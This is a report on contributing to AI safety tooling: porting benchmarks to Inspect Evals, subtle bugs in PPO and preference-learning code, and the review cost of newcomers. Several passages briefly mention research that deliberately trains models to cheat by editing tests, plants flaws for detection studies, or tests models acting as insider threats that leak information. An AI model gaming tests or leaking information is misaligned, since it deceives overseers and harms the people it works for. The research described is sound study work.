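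It also gives no comparison with the paper's scores. The port may be faithful, but nobody had published MACHIAVELLI scores for the same models, so these numbers cannot confirm it. Running the original code and the port side by side with one model would have been a stronger check and would have given results for every game in both versions. It would also have cost more, and the contributor had already run out of credits after 24 games with a Claude Opus model.

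### scBench: a detailed paper and a 20-point gap

scBench tests whether an AI agent can analyse data on gene activity in single cells. The agent receives a data file and a task, such as removing low-quality cells, and writes its answer to a file. A fixed program then marks the answer right or wrong.

*scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026) specifies its evaluation closely, with formulas for five kinds of grader, limits of 100 steps per task, 300 seconds per command and 600 seconds overall, and three runs for every task. It uses an existing agent program called mini-SWE-agent. But the public release contains only 30 of the 394 tasks, to keep the rest out of training data. The published scores are for the full set, so a contributor had no score in the paper to match.

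Amanfu ported the 30 public tasks and published an account of the work in April 2026. Porting the graders was mostly routine, although agents sometimes wrote "6420" as text where the grader required a number, and he had to copy each conversion rule exactly. He found the setup around the tasks much harder to reproduce.

| Setting | Original | Early version of the port | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
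| Tools | One command line, where models usually submit a whole script | Separate command-line and Python tools, with variables lost between Python calls | Lower |
| Opening instructions | A helpful assistant that can do anything | Named the field of biology and the software libraries | Higher |
| Length limit | 100 steps, or about 200 messages | 100 messages | Lower |
| Command output shown to the model | Up to about 1 MB | 16 KB | Lower when a long table is cut off |

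The paper clearly states the limit of 100 steps, but the port at first applied it incorrectly because Inspect counts each message separately. The paper's description of the agent program omits the opening instructions and how much output the model receives, so a contributor has to find both in the code.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 15 of the 30 tasks (50%) in the original setup but only 9 (30%) in the port. Both runs used the same tasks, so only prediction noise matters. The contributor had measured this noise by running Claude Haiku five times. If Sonnet's is similar, the difference between two runs of an identical setup would have a standard error of about 7.9 points, so the 20-point gap is probably more than chance. If the runs had used different sets of tasks, the standard error would be 12.4 points, and the same gap would prove little.

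The same noise makes the 5% rule nearly useless here. Two single runs of an identical setup on these 30 tasks would differ by more than 5 points about half the time. If each score were instead averaged over six runs, as the contributor's analysis recommended, that would happen about 12% of the time.

The transcripts were more informative, because they contained errors about missing variables that came from the separate Python tool and were unrelated to biology. After the contributor switched to running the real mini-SWE-agent inside Inspect, the scores moved closer to the original, though he gives no new figure. Inspect Evals' *scBench* still lists Sonnet at 30%, below GPT-5.1 at 43%, while Workman and colleagues reported the opposite order on the full set, with Sonnet at 44% and GPT-5.1 at 38%. The port's standard errors are about 9 points, so the reversal may be due to chance.

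Even with mini-SWE-agent, some differences remain. The 600-second limit for each task includes the time to download its data, which averages about four minutes on the first run and can reach ten. A model may therefore fail a task before starting it, so Inspect Evals recommends a longer limit.

The contributor also tried accepting answers that an agent had written in its chat messages without saving the required file. This raised pass rates by about 10%, but he dropped it because the original gives no credit for such answers. A more lenient scorer would have brought Sonnet's total closer to 50% but made the port less faithful to the original. A port can match a published score while containing errors that offset each other, just as logits can match when a hook is misplaced.

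### What the instructions settled and what they left open

In both ports, the existing materials already specified the questions, the correct answers and, for scBench, the graders' tolerances. The project's instructions also specified the order of work and the form of the final report. A newcomer could follow these parts without asking anyone, and tests could check most of them.

Neither the paper nor the instructions specified which details of the setup would matter. MACHIAVELLI's random choice and scBench's output limit look minor in the code until someone works out how they affect the score. Workman and colleagues documented their benchmark far better than most of this work requires, but the port still began with four significant differences.

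Contributors also had to decide whether a failure came from the port or was part of the test. Some scBench files, from a laboratory platform called MissionBio, have the extension of a standard format but a different structure inside. Most models try to open them in the usual way and get a confusing error, which looks like a mistake in the port. The scBench contributor checked that the files matched the originals and left them unconverted, concluding that noticing the odd format was part of the task. Converting them would have made the benchmark easier.

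Sometimes the original implementation is wrong, and a port that matches it repeats the error. Abbas and colleagues mention faulty reference implementations as a recurring problem. For example, Inspect Evals includes a port of *Agentic Misalignment*, which tests whether models become insider threats, in some scenarios by leaking information. According to its notes, the port deliberately treats one setting differently because of an issue reported in the original's repository. A contributor who makes such a change can no longer expect an exact match with the published scores and needs another way to show that the port is right.

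Reviewers asked about more than fidelity. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* includes checks on whether an evaluation's name matches what it measures and whether its data and scoring are valid, before a human maintainer makes the final decision. Matching the published scores doesn't settle these questions. For example, a port of MACHIAVELLI could reproduce every number in the paper and still count a badly formatted reply as a moral choice.

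## Training code: why correct work is harder to recognise

Unlike TransformerLens and Inspect, training code changes the model itself. If a contributor gets a detail wrong, the model may still learn something. The model's final score also depends so much on chance that a few runs are rarely enough to tell whether the detail mattered.

### What safety researchers train models for

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A safety team might fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, or to have a deliberate flaw for testing detection methods. If a bug in the code made the flaw weaker than intended, a good detection method could miss it and look useless.

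In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Safety researchers sometimes use it to produce bad behaviour on purpose. For example, they might reward a coding model for passing tests it can edit, and see whether it learns to cheat by editing them. If a bug prevents the model from learning much, they can't conclude anything from the fact that it didn't cheat.

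For many tasks nobody can write down a suitable reward, so researchers try to learn one from people. A person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2019) released the imitation library with algorithms its own researchers commonly used. The library includes this method and several that learn from demonstrations. In the paper *imitation*, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) say the library is mainly used to provide baselines, the existing methods that a new one has to beat. A faulty baseline makes the new method look better than it is.

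### A fault that leaves PPO running

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper that introduced it makes it look simple, but *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists the choices a programmer has to match to reproduce the official code, including one constant that the original paper never mentions. Such choices can matter more than the algorithm's main idea. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found in *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* that these choices account for most of PPO's gain in reward over TRPO, the algorithm it was meant to improve on.

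One of the details concerns what happens when time runs out. PPO trains a policy, which gives each possible action a probability, and a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. After each step it calculates an advantage, which measures how much better the step went than predicted. In its simplest form:

advantage = reward + 0.99 × value of the next state − value of the current state

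The 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. In CartPole, a standard exercise, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 point per step, and the program stops the game at 500 steps. If the pole never fell and the game never stopped, the rewards would be worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 100. Suppose the agent is balancing perfectly when the game stops, and the value function gives 100 for the states before and after the last step. The advantage should be 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0, because nothing unexpected happened. If the code treats the time limit as a fall, it sets the next state's value to 0 and gets 1 + 0.99 × 0 − 100 = −99.

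PPO also passes part of each surprise back to earlier steps. With common settings, that part shrinks by a factor of 0.99 × 0.95 per step, so the action ten steps before the end still receives about −54. PPO then rescales the advantages, but the ones near the end remain the lowest in the batch, so PPO makes those actions less likely. A safeguard called clipping stops lowering an action's probability once it has fallen by a set fraction, often 20%. An action the agent chose half the time would therefore move towards 40%, even though it had kept the pole up. The program reports no error, and the agent can still learn much from the steps far from the limit.

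The official PPO code does not estimate the value after a time limit. According to an ICLR Blog Track post, it should, but the post's implementation keeps the official behaviour in order to reproduce the official results. A contributor could justify correcting this, but the corrected version would match the reference less closely.

Other mistakes are just as hard to notice. PPO is supposed to shuffle its data and work through all of it in small batches. Some programmers instead draw each batch at random. If they draw with replacement, about 37% of the examples go unused in each pass, but training continues as usual.

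Simple checks can catch some of these faults. Before the first update the old and new policies are identical, so the ratio of their probabilities must be exactly 1 for every action. Checking this catches code that reconstructs the probabilities wrongly, but misses the time-limit fault, because the ratio doesn't involve the advantages. The ICLR Blog Track also suggests checking that an implementation scores about 400 on the Atari game Breakout. Only one of three versions of the official code did so, with reported scores of about 275, 114 and 409.

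### How many runs a comparison needs

A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as the model's starting weights. Two runs of the same code with different seeds can end with very different scores.

Suppose final scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 20, and a reviewer runs the old and new versions three times each. The standard error of the difference between the averages is 20 × √(2/3), or about 16 points. If the new version contains a bug that lowers the score by 15 points, its average will be higher than the old version's about 18% of the time. A test at the usual 5% level would detect the loss only about 15% of the time.

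To detect it 80% of the time, the reviewer needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 15² ≈ 28

runs of each version. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the loss to 7.5 points would quadruple the number to about 112.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) shows how misleading small sets of runs can be. It took ten runs of TRPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, that differed only in their random seeds, and split them into two groups of five. A standard test found a difference between the groups with p = 0.0016. That p-value probably exaggerates the evidence, because the test covered the whole course of training, where one lucky run raises many neighbouring points. But a contributor who plotted the two averages could easily have mistaken the difference for an improvement.

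The reviewer also has to estimate how much the scores vary. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds, which gives only a rough estimate. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 20, the true figure could plausibly be between 14 and 37, and the number of runs needed between 13 and more than 90. The formula also assumes that scores are roughly bell-shaped. If most runs succeed and a few collapse completely, for instance, they are not, and the average describes neither group. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warn in *How Many Random Seeds?* that violating a test's assumptions can make its error rates inaccurate.

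Comparing benchmark ports question by question removes much of the noise, and the guide similarly pairs runs that share a seed. Pairing probably helps much less in reinforcement learning. Once the two versions of the code produce a single different action, the runs reach different situations and train on different data, so the shared seed soon stops keeping them similar. On GPUs, even the same code with the same seed may give different results each time.

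All this means that review takes a lot of computing time. ICLR Blog Track gives about four hours for one Breakout run, so checking one change with 28 runs of each version would take 224 hours. Maintainers could halve that time by reusing the same 28 runs of the old version, though an unlucky set would then distort every later comparison. A newcomer is unlikely to have that much computing time, and a volunteer maintainer may not either, so maintainers often have to accept or reject a change on weaker evidence.

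### What outsiders did in the imitation library

Automated tests covered 98% of the imitation library's code when Gleave and colleagues described it. The team still trained the algorithms on five simulated robots, with five random seeds each, because tests alone would not show whether an algorithm learned well. Most of the algorithms came close to expert performance.

One algorithm, AIRL, which infers a reward from demonstrations, did badly on a four-legged robot called Ant. It scored −110, compared with −356 for random actions and 2,408 for the expert, so it closed only about 9% of the gap between random and expert performance. The original AIRL paper reported success on Ant, but with a customised version of the robot. Gleave and colleagues could not tell from these results whether their code was at fault. Taufeeque later proposed changing the library's adversarial algorithms to match the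 original paper's implementation, and the proposal was still open more than a year later, according to Ecosyste.ms' *HumanCompatibleAI/imitation issues and pull requests*.

Outside contributors took on both easy and hard tasks. imitation's *Release Notes* (2023) for version 1.0.0 list six first-time contributors. One of them, lukasberglund, wrote the command-line interface for the SQIL algorithm, which Gleave had requested in an issue, and finished tuning a tutorial that another contributor had started. EdoardoPona added examples of running the library from the command line, and NixGD added partial support for a new input data format. A reviewer can check most of these contributions by running the command or loading the data.

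SQIL itself was harder to check. RedTachyon built it on DQN, an existing algorithm that lacks the "soft" learning rule in SQIL's name, and the imitation library's documentation warns that the name "could be misleading". One test of its performance failed, and Gleave reported another as flaky, meaning it sometimes passed and sometimes failed on the same code. A test that depends on a training run can pass or fail by chance.

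A contributor called timokau found a fault closer to safety research. The library can simulate a person comparing two pieces of behaviour, and timokau reported that the simulated answers were often nearly deterministic. In the usual model of such choices, the simulated person picks the better behaviour 73% of the time when total rewards differ by 1 and 99.995% of the time when they differ by 10, so with rewards on a large scale they almost never make a mistake. A researcher could successfully train a reward model on these answers and conclude that the method copes with human error, although the data contained hardly any.

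The imitation library's *Ways to contribute* asks for unit tests, type annotations and no drop in test coverage, but doesn't mention a training run, so an algorithm that learns badly could meet all the written requirements.

The *imitation* project is no longer a good place to start. According to Ecosyste.ms, its code last changed in January 2025, and it had three new pull requests and no merges in the year to about September 2025. Several small fixes from outsiders, including one for a model that would not load, were still open when the index last listed them.

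### TRL, an active alternative

TRL is Hugging Face's library for fine-tuning language models and training them on preference data or with reinforcement learning. *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports more than 75 methods and hundreds of contributors. Companies also use TRL in their products, so improving it may speed up AI capabilities as well as safety research. A bug that raises no error could affect many models, since Hugging Face counts over 130,000 public models trained with the library.

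TRL keeps new methods in an experimental section, where the code can change or disappear in any release. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, contributors improve a method there by adding tests and a short example and by demonstrating its use. The maintainers move it into the stable section once its interface has settled and enough people want it, though they also weigh how much work it will be to maintain. These criteria make sense for a software project, but a method can be popular and easy to maintain without matching the paper it implements.

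TRL's maintainers write that "training is still too often driven by vibes", because users see a falling loss and a few better samples and decide that a run is working. They plan to have TRL print specific warnings, including one for GRPO, an algorithm that gives a model the same question several times and compares the rewards of its answers. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the model learns to favour the first and last. If all four earn 1, every answer's advantage (its reward relative to the others) is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, though the program keeps running. A newcomer could write and test this warning without training a model, by supplying the four rewards directly.

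### Which tasks a reviewer can check

Unit tests of a loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, are among the best-specified tasks. Direct preference optimization (DPO), one of TRL's stable methods, trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Its loss depends on how much more strongly the model favours the better answer than a frozen copy of the original model does. The two are identical at the start, so this difference is zero and the loss must be ln 2, or about 0.693. A test of this value alone would miss a swapped sign, because zero is the same with either sign. With a difference of 10 and the usual scaling factor of 0.1, correct code gives 0.313 and code with the sign reversed gives 1.313. The test runs in a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time.

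Checkpointing, which saves a run so that it can continue later, can be tested in a similar way. The contributor trains a tiny model for 200 steps, then trains it again with a stop and restart at step 100, and compares the final weights. With fixed seeds on a CPU, they should match. PPO usually lowers its learning rate (the size of its updates) steadily to zero, so a restart that lost the step count would double the rate halfway through. The run would still finish normally, but the weights would differ. A data-loading test can check that each example appears once per pass, and a logging test can compare the recorded numbers with known ones.

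Reorganising code is also manageable if the results are supposed to stay the same. The contributor can run the old and new versions with the same seed and look for the first step where their numbers differ, as with a TransformerLens adapter. ICLR Blog Track reports finding a bug in its own PPO code this way.

New algorithms offer no such comparison unless a trusted implementation already exists. Changes that speed up training also often alter what the model learns. For example, PPO can collect experience from more copies of a game at once, which makes training faster but can lower the final score. TRL's maintainers want GRPO to generate answers and update the model at the same time. Some answers would then come from a slightly outdated model, and a reviewer would have to decide how much worse the learning can get for the change to still be acceptable.

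Distributed training, which splits the work across several processors, can change the calculation. PPO rescales advantages by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose one processor holds advantages of 1 and 3 and another holds 11 and 13. If all four are rescaled together, the 3 becomes −0.78, so training discourages that action. If each processor rescales only its own pair, the 3 becomes +1 and training encourages it. Official PPO already rescales within small batches, and a large study of simulated robots found that doing so made little difference to performance. A contributor might need days and several graphics processors to remove a discrepancy that has little effect on the result.

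## How much supervision the work needs

A maintainer has to review a newcomer's change even when the newcomer can test it exactly. Inspect Evals and TransformerLens have both had too few reviewers, which has kept contributors waiting. Clear specifications seem to shift supervision from senior researchers to maintainers more than they remove it.

### Volunteer cohorts at Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals most closely supervised the volunteers it organised into cohorts. Each cohort worked on ports for five weeks, and one technical project manager oversaw five to ten engineers. Volunteers received a written specification with weekly deadlines. The cohorts held short regular meetings and tracked each task's progress on a shared board.

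According to Abbas and colleagues, the first week introduced volunteers to the project. The manager and another volunteer then reviewed each port's plan and, later, its draft code. The final submission had to include a report of the port's results. Volunteers also worked in pairs, each running the other's port on part of the data.

Peer review saves the manager some work, since another volunteer can easily notice that a port crashes or gives strange results. But two people who are both new to evaluations may miss a subtler fault, such as a scorer that gives credit where the original doesn't.

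Abbas and colleagues don't report how many hours the managers worked. As a rough guide, the programme manager of the Inspect Evals team worked about 20 hours a week in 2025, according to Arcadia Impact. A cohort manager with the same hours would have at most two to four hours a week for each volunteer, or 10 to 20 hours over the whole programme.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that cohorts bring in more contributions while maintaining quality. But they give no completion rate and don't compare the cohorts' ports with those of people who worked alone, so their conclusion is the organisers' impression of their own programme.

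People outside the cohorts got less structure. Maintainers posted issues for the benchmarks they most wanted, answered questions and reviewed the code. *Fit testing AI benchmarking* is a former iOS developer's account of taking this route in 2026. The project accepted his evaluation within three weeks, but an outside group had given him the task and he already knew how to write well-tested code. His reviewer, the project's head of technology and standards, was one of its most senior engineers, though the work may have taken only a few hours of that reviewer's time.

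### What a three-day reply costs

Users and contributors told Arcadia Impact that slow responses were a serious problem, so it set response-time standards, which contributors endorsed. Maintainers would first respond to a pull request within three days and send later responses within 24 hours. They would also answer bug reports within three days, usually with a fix.

In its September 2025 funding request, Arcadia Impact estimated from past data that meeting these standards more than 80% of the time required at least 68 hours of engineering work, and it expected to have fewer than 45. It didn't state the period, but the figures are probably weekly, since it expected to have the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, which comes to 45 hours a week if full time is 37.5 hours.

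The team had asked UK AISI to raise its capacity from 1.5 to 3.0 full-time staff. It got 1.2, because the institute's budget was tight and the contract now had to cover value added tax. On the same 37.5-hour week, 68 hours of work a week takes about 1.8 full-time staff. That would be enough for prompt replies most of the time, but not for growing demand or urgent requests from important users, who sometimes needed an answer within a day.

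Arcadia Impact calculated that £90,000 would pay for about three staff for three months, or roughly £60 an hour. At that rate, filling the shortfall of 23 hours would cost about £1,400 a week. We can't work out the cost of one newcomer's pull request from these figures, because the 68 hours also covered bug reports and the work of experienced contributors.

The testimonials that Arcadia Impact gathered for the request are much more positive. Chooi wrote that reviews were "incredibly fast, usually within 24h", and that maintainers kept following up until his code was merged. Duong reported that maintainers reviewed five of his six pull requests (83%) within three business days, just above the 80% target, and that they tested his changes themselves.

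These accounts and the complaints may both be accurate. Reviews may have become faster after the complaints led to the standards, and the testimonials came before the expected cut in capacity. But Arcadia Impact had asked for statements to support a funding proposal, and a contributor who gave up after weeks of silence was unlikely to send one. Those who sent statements were also well prepared. Chooi was an intern at Amazon's cloud computing division, Duong had experience with other safety libraries, and a third contributor was a software engineer at the data company Cloudera.

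Donors later covered the full $50,000 that the team had requested. By May 2026, the Inspect Evals maintainers were telling contributors to expect a review in a couple of days, after a first check by a language model. A person still reviewed the code and sometimes made small corrections directly to the pull request. The maintainers also warned that reviewers "aren't able to find and fix all issues".

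### The TransformerLens backlog

TransformerLens had a similar shortage until April 2024, when Meyer took over as part-time primary maintainer. In his first month, the project dealt with every waiting pull request and merged about 30 from around 20 people.

If part time meant 20 hours a week, Meyer had about 85 hours that month, or less than three hours for each merged pull request. He spent some of that time on other things, including talking with about a dozen users. So most of the contributions can't have needed much attention once it was somebody's job to provide it.

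The issue tracker was still full of unaddressed reports. Meyer planned to sort them into categories and fix the easy ones. This is also supervision, even though it happens before any newcomer appears, because a maintainer has to turn a user's complaint into a task that someone else can pick up. He also offered to point volunteers to particular unit tests he wanted, which requires a maintainer to know which tests are missing.

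### What an expert's comment is associated with

Neither project has published hours per contribution, but researchers have studied newcomers in open-source software generally. In *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined 48,402 closed good first issues. The issues came from the top 1% of GitHub projects with good first issues, ranked by how many they had. The researchers defined newcomers as people with fewer than three commits (recorded changes to the code) to the project, and experts as the top 20% of contributors by commits over the previous year.

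Experts commented on about 70% of the issues. Typically one expert took part and wrote two comments, which can require an hour of reading and testing. Half of the expert replies came within 8.5 hours of a newcomer's first comment, and three quarters came within about four days. One in ten took more than 56 days. Tan and colleagues cite work by Jensen, King and Kuechler in which replies within 48 hours were associated with more participation later, so a three-day standard may be slow for some newcomers.

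Tan and colleagues also read 43 of the longer discussions. Newcomers were often unsure how to start or what the issue was meant to achieve, even though a maintainer had labelled it as suitable for them. The label therefore doesn't guarantee that a task is well specified. In a survey answered by only 11 newcomers and 32 experts, both groups typically rated an explanation of the issue as very important.

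To see whether help was associated with success, the researchers compared 1,020 issues that newcomers solved with 1,020 that more experienced developers solved. Expert involvement had a coefficient of 0.71 in their statistical model, which Tan and colleagues read as a 71% increase in success. If the model is logistic, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, a coefficient of 0.71 means the odds of success are about twice as high (e^0.71 ≈ 2.03).

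This doesn't show that an expert's comment doubles a newcomer's chances, because the comparison is between issues solved by newcomers and issues solved by others, and it leaves out newcomers who tried and failed. Some of the association may also exist because newcomers' fixes draw expert comments. A newcomer's pull request normally needs an expert's review before it can be merged, and the researchers counted review comments as involvement. An experienced developer who fixes an issue alone may have no reason to comment.

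Expert involvement was, however, associated with lower retention. Of the 1,020 newcomers who solved an issue, 524 contributed to the project again, and those who had expert involvement had roughly half the odds of returning (a coefficient of −0.74). Tan and colleagues suggest that people who manage without help are more able and more motivated, and would have stayed anyway. Another explanation may be that experts comment most on confusing issues, which put people off. The model explained very little of the variation in who returned, so these figures don't justify leaving newcomers without help.

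### A falling merge rate

In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*, Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) tracked newcomers' submissions to 37 of the most popular software projects on GitHub from July 2021 to June 2025. Thirty of the projects used labels for newcomers. The researchers defined a newcomer as anyone making their first pull request to a project.

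Newcomers submitted pull requests for 891 of the 3,300 labelled issues, or 27%, and this share hardly changed. But the share of their pull requests that maintainers merged fell from 61.9% in the year to June 2023 to 42.2% in the year to June 2025. The latest rate would rise to 52.8% if maintainers merged all the pull requests from that year that were still open when the researchers collected the data. This is unlikely, because the researchers waited five months before collecting it and 95% of merges happen within about 80 days.

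Bug fixes had the highest merge rate over the four years, at 68.7%, but made up a smaller share of submissions by the end. This shift explains almost none of the decline in the overall merge rate. With the same mix of tasks as the year to June 2023, the last year's rate would have been nearly the same. The rate for bug fixes fell from 83.5% to 45.9%, while the rate for new features stayed at about 54%.

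The researchers could not predict success from the length of the code or the description. They make no claim about the cause of the decline. Submissions may have got worse, perhaps because of coding agents, or maintainers may have had less time or become stricter. Some rejections also don't reflect quality, because more than one newcomer submitted a pull request for 95 issues, and a project usually needs only one solution.

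### Whether safety projects differ

The projects in both studies are mostly much larger than TransformerLens or Inspect Evals, and findings of this kind don't always carry over from one project to another. In *From First Patch to Long-Term Contributor*, Turzo, Sultana and Bosu (2024) collected 15 recommendations for newcomers from earlier research and tested them on 1,155 GitHub projects and five others. Four were associated with a better chance of having a contribution accepted in most settings. Another four helped in some settings but not in others, and four were associated with a worse chance in most projects.

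Safety projects probably differ in ways that affect supervision, since many of their contributors want to move into the field and so have a reason to finish the work and come back. Tan and colleagues also found that newcomers were less likely to solve issues in less popular projects, but those who did were more likely to contribute again.

On the other hand, small projects may depend on one person for mentoring. In nearly 30% of the projects whose networks Tan and colleagues examined, a single expert did most of it, and these projects were usually smaller and younger. A backlog like TransformerLens's can build up when nobody is available to mentor. Reviewing an evaluation also involves reading transcripts and checking scores, as well as inspecting code. So a safety project could easily have better newcomers than the average project and still spend more time on each of them.

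### When a pull request saves time

Maintainers who want to know whether newcomers save them time can compare two totals. Suppose a task would take a maintainer four hours. If a newcomer submits a solution, the maintainer spends some hours reviewing it, whatever the outcome. If the solution isn't good enough, the maintainer still has to do the task. The pull request therefore saves time on average only if

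review hours < merge probability × hours the maintainer would need to do the task

Review hours here are all the time spent on the newcomer, including answering questions and running and correcting the code. They are averaged over successful and unsuccessful pull requests.

With the merge rates that Hoshikawa and colleagues found, a four-hour task allows the following:

| Newcomers' pull requests | Merge rate | Review hours at break-even |
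|---|---|---|
| All, July 2022 to June 2023 | 61.9% | 2.5 |
| All, July 2024 to June 2025 | 42.2% | 1.7 |
| All, July 2024 to June 2025, if every open one merges | 52.8% | 2.1 |
| Bug fixes, July 2022 to June 2023 | 83.5% | 3.3 |
| Bug fixes, July 2024 to June 2025 | 45.9% | 1.8 |

A maintainer who spent two hours on each pull request would have saved half an hour on average in the earlier year and lost about 20 minutes in the later one. Safety projects would need to use their own merge rates, which may be quite different.

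Writing the task down also takes time, and newcomers take up only 27% of labelled issues. Suppose a maintainer spends one hour reviewing each submission for a four-hour task. At the later merge rate, each submission saves about 0.7 hours, so the average saving per labelled issue is 0.27 × 0.7 hours, or about 11 minutes. If the maintainer spends longer than that making the issue clear enough for a newcomer, the process takes more time than it saves. At the earlier merge rate, the limit would be about 24 minutes.

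This complicates the case for tooling work, which relies on clear specifications to reduce supervision. A good specification may take far more than 11 minutes to write. That time is easier to justify when many tasks can share the specification, as with the TransformerLens adapters, where one guide and one testing program serve every new architecture. It is also justified if several people are already waiting for a task, because then nearly every issue gets taken.

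Bigger tasks can justify more supervision. If an experienced maintainer needed 30 hours to port a benchmark, and a cohort manager spent 10 hours on each volunteer, the programme would save as many hours as it used when a third of the volunteers produced an acceptable port. At 20 hours each, two thirds would have to succeed. Any review by other maintainers would raise both fractions.

The rule also assumes that the maintainers would otherwise do the task themselves, but TransformerLens's many open issues suggest that they often wouldn't. In those cases, a newcomer's fix may be the only one the project ever gets. Reviewing it still takes time, and the maintainers have to judge whether the fix is worth more than what they would otherwise do with that time.

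### Later contributions and training

Reviewing a newcomer's first pull request may take maintainers more time than it saves, but still be worthwhile if the person comes back. Suppose a maintainer spends three hours on a first attempt at a four-hour task, with a 42.2% chance of merging it. The average loss is about 1.3 hours. In Tan and colleagues' sample, about 51% of successful newcomers contributed again. About 22% of first-time submitters would therefore succeed and return, and each of them would later have to save the maintainers about six hours to offset the losses across all first-time submitters.

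If returning contributors need only one hour of review for a four-hour task and succeed 80% of the time, each pull request saves 2.2 hours, so three are enough to make up for the time lost earlier. The calculation mixes data from different projects and years, and the figures for returning contributors are invented. But it suggests that a project can save time overall even if it loses time on most newcomers, as long as a minority stay and soon need less help.

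Some contributors return far more than three times. Duong reports in *1 month full time contributing software to inspect* that he had 56 pull requests merged over seven months, including 28 in the Inspect framework and 25 in Inspect Evals. But he was already maintaining SAELens and Neuronpedia when he started on Inspect full time, and he had a grant for the work, at least at first. Maintainers can't expect the same from a typical newcomer, and they often can't tell in advance who will be like him.

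The rule also leaves out what a newcomer learns from a review. Someone who contributes once and then takes a job at another safety organisation counts as a loss to the project, even if the review made them better at that job. A volunteer maintainer may reasonably decide that training people for other jobs isn't their responsibility, but a funder can see it differently and pay for the supervision. Abbas and colleagues ran the Inspect Evals cohorts partly to build volunteers' skills. They report that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy supported the coordination of those cohorts, while UK AISI paid for development and maintenance. For a funder with that aim, a cohort could be worth the money even if it took more of a manager's time than its ports saved, provided the volunteers went on to use what they learned.

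## Why some projects now restrict outside contributions

By 2026, several projects whose maintainers were already short of time had made it harder for strangers to submit code. Inspect Evals stopped accepting new evaluations because its maintainers could no longer look after so many in one package. Hugging Face and Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, set limits because people were using coding agents to submit more changes than the maintainers could review.

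### Inspect Evals and the cost of upkeep

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a set of examples for the Inspect framework. Contributors added the code for each evaluation to one shared package, so users could install the whole collection at once. By May 2026 the collection had grown to more than 120 evaluations, and on 8 May the maintainers stopped accepting code for new ones. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* attributes the change to conflicts between dependencies and the work of checking quality, and doesn't list coding agents as a reason.

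Dependencies are the other software an evaluation needs to run. An evaluation should give the same results next year as it does today, so its author may want to fix the exact version of each dependency. But if one evaluation needs version 1 of a library and another needs version 2, a shared package can't satisfy both, because Python can normally have only one version installed at a time. Running each evaluation in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own software, would avoid the conflict, but the maintainers think this is still less convenient for users and developers.

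The number of possible conflicts between evaluations grows much faster than the collection. Seventy evaluations form 2,415 pairs, and 120 form 7,140. Few pairs will conflict, but a contributor who ports one benchmark can't easily test it alongside all the others, so the maintainers have to do that testing.

A single dependency can prevent an evaluation from running on a newer version of Python. In September 2026, the evaluation sciknoweval did not run on Python 3.13 because a library it needs, gensim, did not support that version, according to Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026). The project as a whole did not support Python 3.14, mainly because of another library. By November, UK AISI's package page listed every evaluation except sciknoweval as working on both versions. To make this possible, the maintainers had restricted gensim and one other library to older versions of Python,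 and they now skip some tests of a second evaluation on the newer ones.

Users also want to know that an evaluation is accurate. The maintainers saw no easy way to guarantee this without thorough checks, and requiring those for every submission made contributing too slow. A similar problem had already arisen with Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters of servers. The project once kept all its packages in a single repository, which grew too large to sustain. It then had authors keep packages in their own repositories and used a central site to help people find them.

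Inspect Evals now does much the same. An evaluation's author keeps its code in a public repository and submits a short file to the Inspect Evals Register, a list of such evaluations in the project's documentation. The file points to a specific commit, so users get the version the author vouched for, even if the code later changes.

Inspect Evals automatically checks that the repository and commit exist and that the name isn't taken. For a new entry, Claude then checks that the code looks runnable, matches its description, and doesn't do anything dangerous, such as stealing credentials or mining cryptocurrency. An author can appeal an objection they think is mistaken, and a maintainer can overrule Claude's objections.

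None of these checks compares the evaluation's scores with the published ones. Before May, contributors who ported an evaluation had to get within 5% of the reference result or investigate the gap. The project still publishes quality advice, but contributors no longer have to follow it to get an evaluation listed. The MACHIAVELLI listing from June, for instance, includes no comparison with the paper's scores. The maintainers plan to show users which standards each evaluation meets.

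For a newcomer, the register makes it easier to publish a port but harder to find out whether it is correct. Under the old system, a reviewer tested the code and often corrected it. Now the author has to find someone willing to do that, and also has to keep the evaluation working afterwards.

### Who can still submit code to Inspect Evals

The change in May applied only to new evaluations. Under the contribution guide, contributors could still fix existing ones by opening an issue, assigning themselves to it, and submitting the change with tests.

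In their 25 September release, the maintainers went further, saying that they accept pull requests only from contributors they have approved in advance. They repeated the notice in November. They gave no reason and did not explain how to get approval, but they do invite expressions of interest, which is probably the best way to ask. The reason could be upkeep, since someone has to review bug fixes as well as new evaluations, or coding agents, or both.

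People without approval can still report a fault. The maintainers ask them to open an issue and upload the logs of a run that shows the problem, then use those logs to judge its severity and cause. For example, a newcomer could run ten questions, read the transcripts, and upload a log in which the model answers correctly but gets no credit. A maintainer could then confirm the fault quickly and write the fix. The newcomer would have done the slower part, noticing that a low score came from the scorer, not the model.

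Outsiders can still register an evaluation, but the project's instructions differ on how. The guide to the register has authors open a pull request, while *About the Register* has them fill in an issue form. The form is the safer choice for anyone without approval.

### An agent and an issue meant for learners

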